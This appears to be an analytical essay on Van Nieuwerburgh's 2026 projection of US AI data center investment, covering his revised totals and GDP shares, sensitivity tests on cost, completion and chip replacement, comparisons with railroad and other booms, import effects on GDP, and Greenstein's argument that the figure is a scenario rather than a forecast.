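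Van Nieuwerburgh writes in the September draft that the buildout "would double the electricity consumption of the entire U.S. residential sector." He presumably means that the new data centers would use as much electricity as homes already do, which is correct if they run at full power. The sentence can't be literally right, because data centers aren't part of the residential sector. It could also mean that data centers would use twice as much as homes, but that would require about 340 GW running continuously, more than the 183 GW and the later 118 GW combined.

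The comparison holds only if the data centers average 94% of their capacity all year, which would use 1,500 TWh. Dataconomy puts average utilization at 59% today and expects 69% by 2035. At 69%, the 183 GW of data centers would use about 1,100 TWh, or roughly three-quarters of residential consumption. At 59%, they would use about 950 TWh.

Current electricity use also points to a lower figure. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that data centers account for 5.9% of US electricity consumption. That is about 240 TWh a year. The roughly 57 GW now in place would use 500 TWh a year at full power, so existing sites seem to average about half of their capacity. This comparison is imperfect because the consumption and capacity figures come from different sources, and some sites opened recently and are still installing equipment. Large training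 campuses should also run closer to their limits than ordinary data centers do. But an average of 94% across the whole industry would be far above current use.

The same article reports a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF that US data centers will have 194 GW of capacity by 2035 and use about 20% of the country's electricity. At full power, 194 GW would use 1,700 TWh a year, which would be 20% of national consumption only if that consumption doubled to about 8,500 TWh. If consumption instead grew to 5,000 TWh, the data centers' share would be 1,000 TWh, or 59% of what they could use at full power. Even at that rate, Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW would add demand equal to about two-thirds of current residential consumption in eight years.

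## How far the total moves when an assumption changes

Between March and October 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh published three totals for nearly the same amount of construction.

| Version | New US capacity by 2032 | Total investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | 200 GW | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| September draft | 183 GW | $10.3 trillion | 3.63% |
| October working paper | 188 GW | nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

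The highest total is 26% above the lowest, but the highest capacity is only 9% above the lowest and is paired with the lowest total. Most of the difference in totals therefore comes from how Van Nieuwerburgh priced the gigawatts and which spending he counted.

### From $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion

The March total priced 200 GW at a flat $41 billion each, and the 200 GW was an upper limit, since Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that capacity could grow "by as much as" that amount. In September he made three changes, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of what each was worth:

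| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| March total | | $8.2 trillion |
| 183 GW by 2032 instead of 200 GW | −$0.7 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| Cost rises 4% a year | +$1.3 trillion | $8.8 trillion |
| Early spending on sites that open after 2032 | +$1.5 trillion | $10.3 trillion |

Van Nieuwerburgh expected less capacity by 2032 than he had in March, which alone would have lowered the total. It still rose by $2.1 trillion because he assumed higher future prices and counted spending on unfinished sites. Counting that spending is reasonable in an estimate of investment, because builders would spend the money before the end of 2032. But because the total includes it, dividing $10.3 trillion by 183 GW gives about $56 billion per gigawatt, more than he expects a gigawatt to cost even in 2032.

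### Why more capacity came with a lower total in October

*The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026), a commentary for the Washington research group Technology Policy Institute, attributes the October figures to the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

Five more gigawatts at 2029 prices would add about $0.2 trillion, so some other change must have lowered the total by more than $1.5 trillion. The obvious candidate is the exclusion of spending on sites that open after 2032. The September total included spending on about 300 GW of sites, of which only 183 GW would open by then. Leaving out the other sites would lower the total without changing the capacity that opens by 2032.

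EconoTimes reports that the October scenario "leaves later proposals out", which could mean sites that open after 2032 or projects that developers had not yet announced. Unannounced projects can't explain the fall, because the September total didn't include them either.

The revenue estimates suggest that prices or timing changed as well. According to EconoTimes, the yearly revenue needed from the new capacity fell from $3.725 trillion in September to $3.55 trillion in October. Per gigawatt, it fell about 7%, from $20.4 billion to $18.9 billion. If the required return, profit margin and equipment life stayed the same, the average gigawatt must have become about 7% cheaper. The 2025 price of a campus hadn't changed, so he must have assumed either that builders buy earlier or that costs rise more slowly. With costs rising 4% a year, buying everything almost two years earlier would produce the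 same 7% drop.

On that reading, a lower cost per gigawatt cut the September total by about $0.6 trillion, and lower spending on later sites cut it by roughly another $1 trillion. This is an inference from four published numbers, and a change in the revenue formula would undermine it. The share of GDP and the dollar total both fell by about an eighth, so a different GDP forecast explains little of the lower percentage.

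The October working paper is the latest version under Van Nieuwerburgh's name, so nearly $9 trillion better reflects his current estimate. But the $10.3 trillion figure is still in use. Brookings used it to introduce his podcast interview, which took place on 8 October, three days after the date on the working paper. In 许's account of the interview, he discusses 3.63% of GDP, not 3.2%. EconoTimes returned to $10.3 trillion in November, three weeks after reporting the lower number. Greenstein takes the change between drafts as a reason not to treat any one version as a forecast.

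### The alternatives in the paper

Greenstein found the capacity estimate in the appendix of the October paper, where it is called the "realized-capacity scenario". It draws on a consulting firm's records of thousands of planned and actual projects. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh relied on a government laboratory's count. If the September draft already used the consulting firm's records, the change of source could explain much of the growth in the list of projects since March.

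Van Nieuwerburgh's published alternatives mostly take the investment total as given. In the interview he varied GDP growth, which changes investment as a percentage of GDP but not in dollars. In the October version he varied the profit margin and the life of the equipment, which change the revenue that owners need. Neither set of alternatives gives a high and a low figure for investment itself.

### Changing one assumption at a time

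The yearly reconstruction of the September total makes it possible to test the assumptions separately. As a formula, it is:

total = sum over 2025–2032 of [work in year *t* × *c* × (1 + *g*)^(*t* − 2025)]

*c* is the cost of a gigawatt in 2025, and *g* is the cost escalation. With *c* at $41 billion and *g* at 4%, 209 GW of work costs $10.1 trillion. That is 2% below the published $10.3 trillion, so the percentages in the next table are a better guide than the dollar amounts. All the results are new calculations, not figures from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper.

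| Assumption changed | Working | Total ($ trillion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 GW of work, $41 billion rising 4% a year | 10.1 | |
| Completion rate 25% lower (43% instead of 57%) | 10.14 × 0.75 | 7.6 | −25% |
| Completion rate at its historical average (67%) | 10.14 × 353 ÷ 300 | 11.9 | +18% |
| Cost of $36 billion per GW | 10.14 × 36 ÷ 41 | 8.9 | −12% |
| Cost of $60 billion per GW | 10.14 × 60 ÷ 41 | 14.8 | +46% |
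| No cost escalation | 209 × $41 billion | 8.6 | −15% |
| Cost escalation of 8% | Same yearly work, prices rising 8% a year | 12.0 | +18% |
| Two-year delay, with building continuing at its 2026 pace | 172 GW of work | 8.3 | −18% |
| Two-year delay, with no building in 2027 and 2028 | 138 GW of work | 6.8 | −33% |
| Sites that open after 2032 excluded | 209 − 36 = 173 GW of work | 8.2 | −19% |

The total is proportional to the **cost per gigawatt** and changes by about $0.25 trillion for every $1 billion change in that cost. The $36 billion figure from Bernstein analysts excludes the cost of strengthening the grid. Adding the $2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh allows for power connections would raise that figure to $38 billion, which would give a total of $9.4 trillion.

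The $14.8 trillion total probably overstates the effect of using Jensen Huang's lowest figure, $60 billion per gigawatt. It assumes that this is the 2025 price and that the price rises 4% a year, reaching $79 billion by 2032. If Huang had later and more expensive machines in mind, his figure already includes some of that increase. At a constant $60 billion, the total would be $12.5 trillion.

Each percentage point in the completion rate changes the total by about $0.18 trillion. A rate of 43% would reduce capacity from 300 GW to 225 GW, with 137 GW of it open by 2032, and lower the total to $7.6 trillion. Some of that capacity is already in use, so a lower rate can't affect every site. If the cut spared everything due to open in 2025 and 2026, the total would be $7.7 trillion.

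A less severe test uses the 48% rate from the case in which newcomers to the industry build nothing, which would lower the total to about $8.5 trillion. These results include no spending on cancelled sites. Developers who stop halfway through construction would already have spent part of the money, so late cancellations would reduce investment less than early ones.

**Cost escalation.** Each percentage point in the escalation rate changes the total by about $0.4 trillion. The effect is this large because spending is concentrated late in the period. The average dollar is spent in 2029, after several years of cost increases. The effect would be larger if builders spent less in the first years than the reconstruction assumes, as the evidence for 2025 suggests, and made up the difference later.

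**Delay.** The effect of a two-year delay depends on how much builders do in the meantime. In the milder version, they do 17 GW of work in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028, then follow the original path two years late. In the harsher version, they do nothing in 2027 and 2028, and the total falls to $6.8 trillion. A complete stop seems very unlikely with so many sites under construction, so that figure is best read as a lower limit for a delay of this length. Builders would still spend most of the missing money, but after 2032.

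Ordinary delays would change the total less. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72% of data centers due to open within the next four quarters had opened on time. Its analysts expect about 60% of the capacity due in the coming year to arrive on schedule. If 40% of each year's work from 2027 onward slipped by one year, the total would fall by about $0.7 trillion, or 7%. About 14 GW of the 2032 work, worth nearly $0.8 trillion, would move into 2033, outside the projection period. Higher prices for work delayed within the period would offset about $0.1 trillion of that.

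Goldman Sachs also warns that projects with later opening dates are less likely to open as planned, so the slippage could be worse in later years. But Van Nieuwerburgh already puts 118 GW after 2032, so applying a further delay to his dates may count some of the same lateness twice.

**Later sites.** Excluding spending on sites that open after 2032 takes $1.9 trillion off the reconstructed total, compared with $1.5 trillion in the simpler calculation from March to September. The reduction is larger because the reconstruction assumes builders open 36 GW a year after 2032, rather than a steady 23 GW, and so have more unfinished work at the end of 2032. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction typically takes 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits, which is consistent with the two years assumed here. A shorter building time would reduce the spending on later sites, because builders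 would start fewer of them before the end of 2032.

### Replacing the chips

All of these calculations assume that owners equip each data center once. Buildings and substations last for decades, but Van Nieuwerburgh warned in March that AI hardware has a short economic life and a high risk of becoming obsolete. If owners replace the equipment in their first sites before the end of 2032, the spending on replacements is also investment in AI infrastructure.

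The $10.3 trillion almost certainly leaves out the cost of replacing equipment. In the abstract of the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes the spending as the cost of the 183 GW buildout "together with investment in projects completed later", and doesn't mention replacement. The reconstruction also comes within about $0.2 trillion of his total without any replacement spending. EconoTimes reports that his revenue test gives IT equipment a useful life of six years, so depreciation affects how much the owners must earn but not how much they invest.

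The missing amount depends on when the first sites opened. Suppose that owners replace all the IT equipment *L* years after a site opens, and that the new equipment uses the same power. With equipment at $28 billion per gigawatt in 2025 and rising 4% a year:

replacement spending in year *t* = GW equipped in year (*t* − *L*) × $28 billion × 1.04^(*t* − 2025)

"GW equipped" includes sites that have already had one replacement. Using the openings in the reconstruction, which rise from 9 GW in 2025 to 36 GW in 2032, gives these results:

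| Equipment life | Capacity re-equipped by 2032 | Added cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 22 GW | $0.8 trillion | 8% |
| 5 years | 39 GW | $1.4 trillion | 14% |
| 4 years | 60 GW | $2.1 trillion | 21% |
| 3 years | 107 GW | $3.8 trillion | 37% |

If equipment lasts six years, only the sites that opened in 2025 and 2026 need replacements by 2032. If it lasts three years, every site that opened by 2029 needs them, and the sites from 2025 and 2026 need them twice. Halving the equipment's life therefore more than quadruples the cost of replacing it through 2032.

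These estimates exclude data centers that opened before 2025. Their owners will also have to replace equipment, but much of it is ordinary servers, which cost far less than GPU racks. The estimates also assume that owners replace everything. If they replaced only the GPU racks and kept the storage and the network between racks, the cost with a three-year life would be about $3.1 trillion.

A chip with a useful life of three years can still work after that. Owners can move older chips to less demanding jobs and keep running them as long as customers pay more than the cost of the electricity. A shortage of power weakens the case for keeping them, because a newer rack could do more calculations with the same electricity. For an owner who can't get a larger grid connection, replacing old racks may be the quickest way to add computing power. A six-year life is plausible if power is plentiful,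 but it looks long if power remains scarce and new chips keep improving quickly.

Most of the replacement cost falls after the projection ends. At 2032 prices, the equipment in 183 GW of data centers would cost about $6.7 trillion to replace. Replacing a sixth of it each year would cost $1.1 trillion a year, and replacing a third would cost $2.2 trillion. For comparison, the whole projected buildout averages $1.3 trillion a year.

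The October revenue figures provide a check on this estimate. EconoTimes reports that shortening the equipment life from six years to three raises the revenue needed by $2.15 trillion a year. At the paper's 50% margin, that is just under $1.1 trillion of extra operating cash flow, almost exactly the difference between the two replacement costs. The scale looks right, although the revenue test also includes a return on the investment.

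### Which assumptions matter most

Over the ranges tested, the cost per gigawatt has the largest effect. The total is $5.9 trillion higher at $60 billion than at $36 billion. The completion rate comes next, with a gap of $4.3 trillion between its low and high values, followed by cost escalation, with a gap of $3.4 trillion between 0% and 8%. A three-year equipment life adds $3.8 trillion, more than any other change except a cost of $60 billion. The milder delay and the exclusion of later sites each reduce the total by a little under $2 trillion, and a six-year equipment life adds less than $1 trillion.

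This order depends on how wide a range seems reasonable for each assumption. The cost per gigawatt comes first only because of Huang's estimate, which is well above the others. Without it, the completion rate would lead. Another way to compare them is to ask how far each would have to move to take $1 trillion off the total:

- the cost of a gigawatt would have to fall from $41 billion to $37 billion
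- the completion rate would have to fall from 57% to 51%
- cost escalation would have to fall from 4% to 1.5% a year
- the growth in building would have to stall for a little over a year

None of these changes would be surprising. Bernstein's cost estimate is already below $37 billion, and an escalation of 1.5% would only mean that data centers became slightly cheaper relative to other goods. Other projections are uncertain too. Goldman Sachs notes that prominent estimates of total AI capital investment over the next five years range from $4 trillion to $8 trillion.

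### Assumptions that move together

Adding up the rows of the sensitivity table would be misleading, because the effects multiply and because the same event can change several assumptions at once. For example, a shortage of equipment or power would delay construction and raise prices. Goldman Sachs names supply-chain problems and labor shortages as the most common causes of delay, and both also make building more expensive.

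If growth in building stalled for two years and costs rose 8% a year instead of 4%, builders would do 172 GW of work instead of 209 GW, a fall of 18%. They would still spend $9.8 trillion, only 3% less than in the original calculation. In a shortage, the total could therefore turn out nearly right even if the country ended up with much less computing capacity than Van Nieuwerburgh expects.

If demand were strong, developers would finish more of their projects and chipmakers could charge more for equipment. If the completion rate rose to 67% and costs rose 8% a year, the total would be $14.1 trillion. Owners would probably also replace their chips sooner, which would add to that figure. Such a boom might not be physically possible, though, because more projects would compete for the same grid connections and construction workers, and some would be delayed.

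A fall in demand would have the opposite effects, and delays would offset them less. Developers would cancel projects, chipmakers would have to cut prices, and few companies would start work on sites that open after 2032. With a completion rate of 43%, a constant cost of $36 billion per gigawatt and no spending on later sites, the total would be $4.7 trillion. That is close to half of the October estimate, a level of building that Greenstein considers plausible.

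## What 3.63% of GDP means beside earlier investment booms

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh put AI investment at 2.8% of GDP and nineteenth-century railroad investment at 2.4%, making AI's share about a sixth larger. By September his figures were 3.63% and 2.24%, making it 62% larger. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, gives 3.22% for AI from the October version and the same 2.24% for railroads, making AI's share 44% larger. AI's share is the larger one in all three comparisons, but the size of the difference depends on the GDP forecast, the years chosen for each boom and the kinds of spending counted.

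### The GDP behind the percentage

At $1.29 trillion a year, a share of 3.63% implies an average GDP of about $35.5 trillion. US GDP was only about $30.8 trillion in 2025, so the percentage has a growth forecast built into it. If nominal GDP grows at a constant rate *n*, then:

average GDP = 2025 GDP × [(1 + *n*)⁸ − 1] ÷ 8*n*

These are the results for $10.3 trillion of investment:

| Nominal GDP growth | Average GDP, 2025–2032 | Investment as a share of GDP |
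|---|---|---|
| 3% | $34.2 trillion | 3.76% |
| 4% | $35.5 trillion | 3.63% |
| 5% | $36.8 trillion | 3.50% |
| 7% | $39.5 trillion | 3.26% |

Growth of 4% a year reproduces the published share. The formula also reproduces the 2.8% in the March draft with the 5% growth rate Van Nieuwerburgh gave there. He therefore seems to have assumed slower growth in September, which raised the AI share by just over 0.1 percentage points.

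According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh offered two alternatives in the Brookings interview. He said the share would be about 3.5% with 5% nominal growth (3% inflation plus 2% real growth), which matches the table. If AI raised productivity enough for real GDP to grow by 4% a year, he said, the share would still be about 3%. With 3% inflation, however, nominal growth would be about 7% and the share would be 3.3%. Nominal GDP would have to grow by more than 9% a year to bring the share down to 3.0%.

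He may have rounded, or averaged the yearly percentages instead of dividing total spending by total GDP. Averaging gives a lower result, about 3.1% in the fast-growth case, because most of the spending comes late, when GDP is larger. He is right on his broader point that a one-point change in GDP growth makes little difference. It moves the share by about 0.13 percentage points, while a $1 trillion change in investment moves it by 0.35.

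These calculations keep investment fixed in dollars while GDP changes. If GDP grew faster because of higher inflation, data centers would probably cost more too, and investment's share of GDP would fall by less than the table shows. In the September figures, the cost of a gigawatt and nominal GDP both rise by about 4% a year, so a gigawatt costs about 0.13% of a year's GDP whenever it is built. The share rises only because builders do more work each year. In the yearly reconstruction of the $10.3 trillion, it goes from 1.7% in 2025 to 4.8% in 2032.

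### Railroads, highways and the rest

The figures for earlier booms also changed between the drafts. In the right-hand column, the railroad and telecommunications figures come from the September paper, as EconoTimes reports them, and the highway, canal and electrification figures come from the interview.

| Boom | March draft | September paper and October interview |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
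| Highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% (1950s) |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| Canals | not included | 0.66% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| AI data centers (2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

A change of period could explain the highway figure. Congress approved the interstate system in 1956, so an average for the whole decade would include several years before the main work began. But the telecommunications figure rose by more than a third while covering the same eight years, so he must have used different data or a wider definition for it.

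The change of period probably explains only part of the drop in the railroad figure. Dropping 1865 to 1869 would lower the average from 2.4% to 2.24% only if investment in those five years had averaged about 3.1% of GDP, which seems high for a time when construction was still recovering from the Civil War. The estimate for electrification fell by more than half, the largest revision. Because the historical figures changed this much in six months, they are good for ranking the booms but not for calculating precise ratios.

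Van Nieuwerburgh told Klein that researchers had measured the earlier booms in different ways, some from very old records, and that he wasn't aiming for "false precision". He also said that railroad investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years, and that the railroad data leave out locomotives and rail cars.

The first of those two facts contradicts one popular version of his claim. In its summary of the March draft, Columbia Business School describes 2.8% of GDP as "larger than the railroad boom at its peak", but that figure exceeds only the railroad average. A fair comparison would be between the railroads' peak years, at over 4%, and the last years of the AI projection, which reach 4% to 5% in the reconstruction. On that basis the two booms are about the same size.

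The averages also cover different lengths of time. The railroad figure spans 21 years, including a severe slump. Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, and as Tiarsmith recounts, the crash bankrupted more than a hundred railroads and led to a five-year depression. The AI projection covers eight years of rising investment. If the eight busiest years of railroad building had averaged 3.63% of GDP, the other thirteen would have averaged 1.4%, which is plausible for such an erratic industry.

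Adding up the yearly shares puts railroads ahead of AI. Railroad investment between 1870 and 1890 totaled about 47% of one year's GDP, compared with 29% for the AI projection. On the March figures, 18 years of highway building also totaled 29%. AI investment may continue after 2032, and a country can find it harder to raise a given sum in eight years than in twenty. But the projection doesn't support a claim about the total size of AI investment relative to the economy, only about its pace.

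### Leaving out the trains, or the computers

The railroad figure is too low because it leaves out locomotives and cars. One way to compare the two booms is to leave equipment out of the AI figure too. Computers correspond roughly to a railroad's trains, and IT equipment makes up 68% of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. Without it, the AI share falls from 3.63% to about 1.2% of GDP, which is close to the newer figures for highways and telecommunications and about half the figure for railroads.

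This test removes a larger share of AI spending than of railroad spending. Computers account for most of what a data center costs, while trains were a modest part of what railroads cost, because most of the money went to land, track, bridges and stations. If trains and computers are both counted, railroads would reach 3.63% only if companies had spent about 62 cents on locomotives and cars for every dollar they spent on the lines themselves. They probably spent much less, so AI spending should still exceed the railroad average, though by a smaller margin.

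The highway figure has the same problem to a greater degree because it leaves out the vehicles that drivers and trucking companies bought. In the 1950s, Americans spent considerably more on new vehicles than governments spent on highways, so including vehicles would make the highway boom look much larger. The electrification figure may also leave out the motors and appliances that customers bought, depending on how he defined it. The AI figure includes more of the total cost because a data center's owner usually buys or leases the building and the computers as parts of one project.

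The 1.2% figure is a better measure of long-lasting investment because it excludes the short-lived computers. It covers the buildings and substations, which may stay in use as long as railroad lines and highways did.

### What the country spends already

Investment is still well below the projected average. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) estimates that AI data centers, their computers and their networks took about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure took about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. The method resembles the Federal Reserve economists' check against the national accounts, with a separate estimate for networking equipment.

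In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman gets higher numbers for the third quarter of the year. He puts spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at an annual rate of about $840 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, which already exceeds both the telecommunications boom and the railroad average. But that total includes much that businesses would have bought without AI. The part above the 2015–2022 trend was 1.3% of GDP.

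If AI investment was 0.8% of GDP in 2025 and 1.3% in 2026, it would have to average about 4.5% from 2027 to 2032 to reach 3.63% overall. Even if all of Furman's 2.5% counted for both years, the remaining six would have to average 4%. The above-trend figures probably miss some spending on AI, but these rough calculations suggest that AI investment would have to stay for six years at a level the railroads reached only in their best years.

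### Why GDP rises by much less

Investment equal to 3.63% of GDP doesn't make GDP 3.63% larger, mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Statisticians add up GDP from spending, then subtract the part that paid for foreign goods:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company in Texas buys a $4 million rack of chips assembled in Mexico. Investment rises by $4 million, imports rise by $4 million, and GDP doesn't change. If the company spends the same amount on a building put up by local workers with American materials, GDP rises by $4 million.

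Nvidia is an American company, but most of its production takes place elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes a supply chain in which American firms design the chips, factories mostly in Asia make them, and other firms assemble the servers, often abroad. In 2025 the imported servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports that year, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study cited by Fortune (2026). Imports of those products had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3%.

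Estimates of how much AI adds to growth therefore depend heavily on whether economists subtract the imports. Furman earlier calculated that, without investment in data centers and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He subtracted the investment but not the imports that supplied it. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh similarly claimed that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025.

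Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy did subtract imports. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualized growth before imports were subtracted and almost 0.3 points after. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the nine months, technology accounted for about 20% of growth, and consumer spending contributed more than technology in each quarter. Their technology category includes software, so it is broader than data centers.

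The pattern continued in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Harici reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to that growth. Net imports of computers and their parts subtracted 0.45 points.

Subtracting all of the imports may remove slightly too much, because part of the price of an imported server pays for chip design in California. Carpinelli and colleagues note that the statistics understate what the United States produces if they don't fully record that income as an American export.

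### Furman's simulation

The accounting doesn't show how the rest of the economy responds to the spending, so Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting and policy analysis. He compared the economy with and without the above-trend spending, which began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of this spending went to imports, with shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction.

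GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom, and unemployment was 0.1 percentage points lower. Imports account for nearly all of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. Rising stock prices, which encourage people to spend, had a larger effect than the construction itself did once imports were subtracted. With stock prices included, GDP was 0.6% higher and unemployment was 0.3 percentage points lower.

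Interest rates also limit the effect. Furman describes an economy already at full employment by the Federal Reserve's standards, with inflation above its target. In those conditions, extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages home building and other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–2024 to 16.1%, though AI may not explain all of the decline.

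Furman also estimates that if above-trend spending stayed at 1.6% of GDP, the level he expects by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028. If that spending kept rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the gain would be about 0.7%. The second case is closer to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, where the share rises by a little under half a point a year in the reconstruction. Furman cautions that these estimates come from one model, which leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

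Van Nieuwerburgh's import shares suggest roughly how much of the projected 3.63% of GDP the United States would produce itself. If 75% of the spending goes to imports, the domestic part is 0.9% of GDP. If imports make up 90% of spending on IT equipment and 10% of everything else, in the proportions of the 200 MW campus, the domestic part is 1.3%. The railroads depended far more on American labor and materials, so they were probably the larger boom as a source of domestic work. More chip factories in the United States would raise the domestic share, but building them and training workers would take years.

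Even the domestic part of the investment raises growth only while it is increasing. If investment rose from 3% of GDP to 3.5% in one year, and two-thirds of the increase paid for imports, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth. If it then stayed at 3.5%, it would add nothing further, and a fall would subtract from growth. Because rises and falls have roughly equal and opposite effects in the Federal Reserve's model, Furman finds that an end to both the data center boom and the stock gains would take about half a point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second.

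Finished data centers also add to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack costing about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at the prices cloud companies quote. They conclude that such sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. Sales to consumers, governments and foreign customers count directly. But when a carmaker rents the same computers to run its factories, statisticians count the rent as a cost of making cars, so GDP rises only if the computers help it make more or better cars. The estimate also assumes that the racks stay fully occupied at quoted prices, which would be harder to sustain with 183 GW of new capacity on the market.

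## The case that the figure is a scenario and not a forecast

Greenstein, a professor at Harvard Business School, published his criticism on 26 October 2026. It addresses the October version of the projection, which gives figures of 188 GW, nearly $9 trillion and 3.2% of GDP, so it applies more strongly to the larger September figure of $10.3 trillion. He expects massive investment in data centers but concludes that "nearly 3 percent of GDP is unlikely". About half of the 3.2% seems plausible to him.

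### Greenstein's argument

Greenstein first saw the figure in online discussions, where people were repeating it as conventional wisdom. It struck him as too high, because spending that much would require redirecting enormous amounts of labor and material. He traced it to a paper in which Van Nieuwerburgh assumed a path of construction to study how companies would finance a very large building boom. Greenstein calls this path a reasonable scenario, and he thinks the financing question is worth asking even if companies build only half as much. He objects to people treating the scenario as a prediction.

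A scenario, in his terms, works out what would happen under a chosen set of assumptions. A forecast is a claim about what is likely to happen once prices, bottlenecks, politics and companies' reactions have had their effect, and it gives probabilities to several outcomes:

expected investment = sum of (probability of each outcome × investment in that outcome)

The earlier sensitivity tests gave about $4.7 trillion if demand is weak, $10.1 trillion on the September assumptions and $14.1 trillion in a boom. If these cases have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, expected investment is $8.7 trillion; with 60%, 30% and 10%, it is $7.3 trillion. These probabilities are only illustrations, but a forecast needs probabilities for its scenarios, and Van Nieuwerburgh's published figures don't include any.

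The distinction matters to Greenstein because public officials use forecasts to decide on transmission lines, power plants, electricity rates, tax breaks and water allocations. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how a public power agency in Washington State, which had relied on a mistaken forecast of electricity demand, announced in 1983 that it couldn't pay $2.25 billion in bonds. The bonds lost nearly 90% of their value. London Economics International (2025) argued in a report for an environmental law group that data centers make such mistakes more expensive because each one is so large. If the demand never appears, other customers will probably pay for what the utility built. The Bulletin article suggests that planners prepare for a range of outcomes instead of a single "most likely" one,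 and that utilities require deposits from developers.

Greenstein's point about labor and material is weaker because so much of the equipment is imported. If Furman's import shares are right, American workers and suppliers would provide only 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points of the 3.2% of GDP. That isn't a massive redirection of the whole economy, though it could massively redirect the work of electricians.

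Greenstein's alternative, half of the October scenario, is about $4.5 trillion, or 1.6% of GDP, which would put AI below the railroads but above highways and telecommunications. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that would pay for about 94 GW of capacity, or 12 GW a year. Goldman Sachs counts 8.5 GW of new US capacity in 2025, up from 6.4 GW in 2024, and developers have scheduled 13.6 GW for 2026. Greenstein's estimate therefore implies that construction will stay near the pace scheduled for 2026, while Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario requires it to keep growing for several more years.

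Greenstein's own cost figures make his halving of the investment harder to defend. The Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available*, a summary of a talk he gave at the institute's Aspen forum, puts the cost of a 150 MW building at $2 billion to $4 billion and its hardware at $5 billion to $15 billion. Together, that is $47 billion to $127 billion per gigawatt, compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion. At those prices, 94 GW would cost $4.4 trillion to $11.9 trillion. Even if companies build only half the capacity, as Greenstein expects, his estimate of the share of GDP could still be wrong.

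### Requests for power and announced projects

Utilities and grid operators have good reason to doubt developers' plans. A developer that needs power for one campus can ask several utilities at once and build wherever it gets a connection first. Each utility records a request, so the same campus can appear in the national total several times. Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics told an industry panel that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was talking about 400 GW of data center demand, and that at most 10% of it would happen. His remark, published by the valuation firm Marshall & Stevens, was an offhand judgment.

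The Texas number also suggests that Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't start from raw requests. His list for the whole country has 527 GW, and the Texas requests alone equal three-quarters of that. He probably uses a much more selective list, so a 10% completion rate for Texas requests is compatible with his 57% for projects nationwide.

RMI (2025), a clean-energy research institute, found that US utilities overestimated ten-year growth in electricity demand by 17% between 2006 and 2023. That error is small compared with the 43% of capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh already excludes. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*, PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, lowered its forecast of demand growth in January 2026. BloombergNEF later raised its own forecast sharply.

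The research institute EPRI advises planners to treat announced capacity as an indicator of the project pipeline, not as a forecast of near-term peak demand. New data centers take several years to reach full use, and their peak demand usually stays well below the stated maximum. On-site power and flexible operation also reduce what they draw from the grid at peak times. But only part of this warning about electricity applies to investment. An owner who fully equips a 200 MW campus and runs it at 120 MW has still paid for 200 MW of capacity. Investment does fall if the owner installs only half the racks.

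Construction records pose a more direct challenge. Brandsaas and colleagues put all announced plans for US data centers at a little over $1 trillion in the fall of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh's 527 GW would cost $21.6 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. Some of the difference comes from projects announced since then, and the construction records probably omit some equipment. Even if they omitted all of it, $1 trillion would correspond to only about 77 GW, at $13 billion per gigawatt for the building and its power connections.

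Either developers have announced projects at an extraordinary rate since that count, or Van Nieuwerburgh's list includes many projects too tentative to appear in the construction records. If the list includes many such projects, a completion rate 10 percentage points below the historical average may still be too high.

### Shortages and local opposition

Even a developer who intends to build may not be able to do so on time. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), a study by the financial services firm Marex, describes much of the announced capacity as inflated or postponed and calls it "bragawatts". It attributes this to slow permits, long queues for grid connections, and shortages of equipment and labor.

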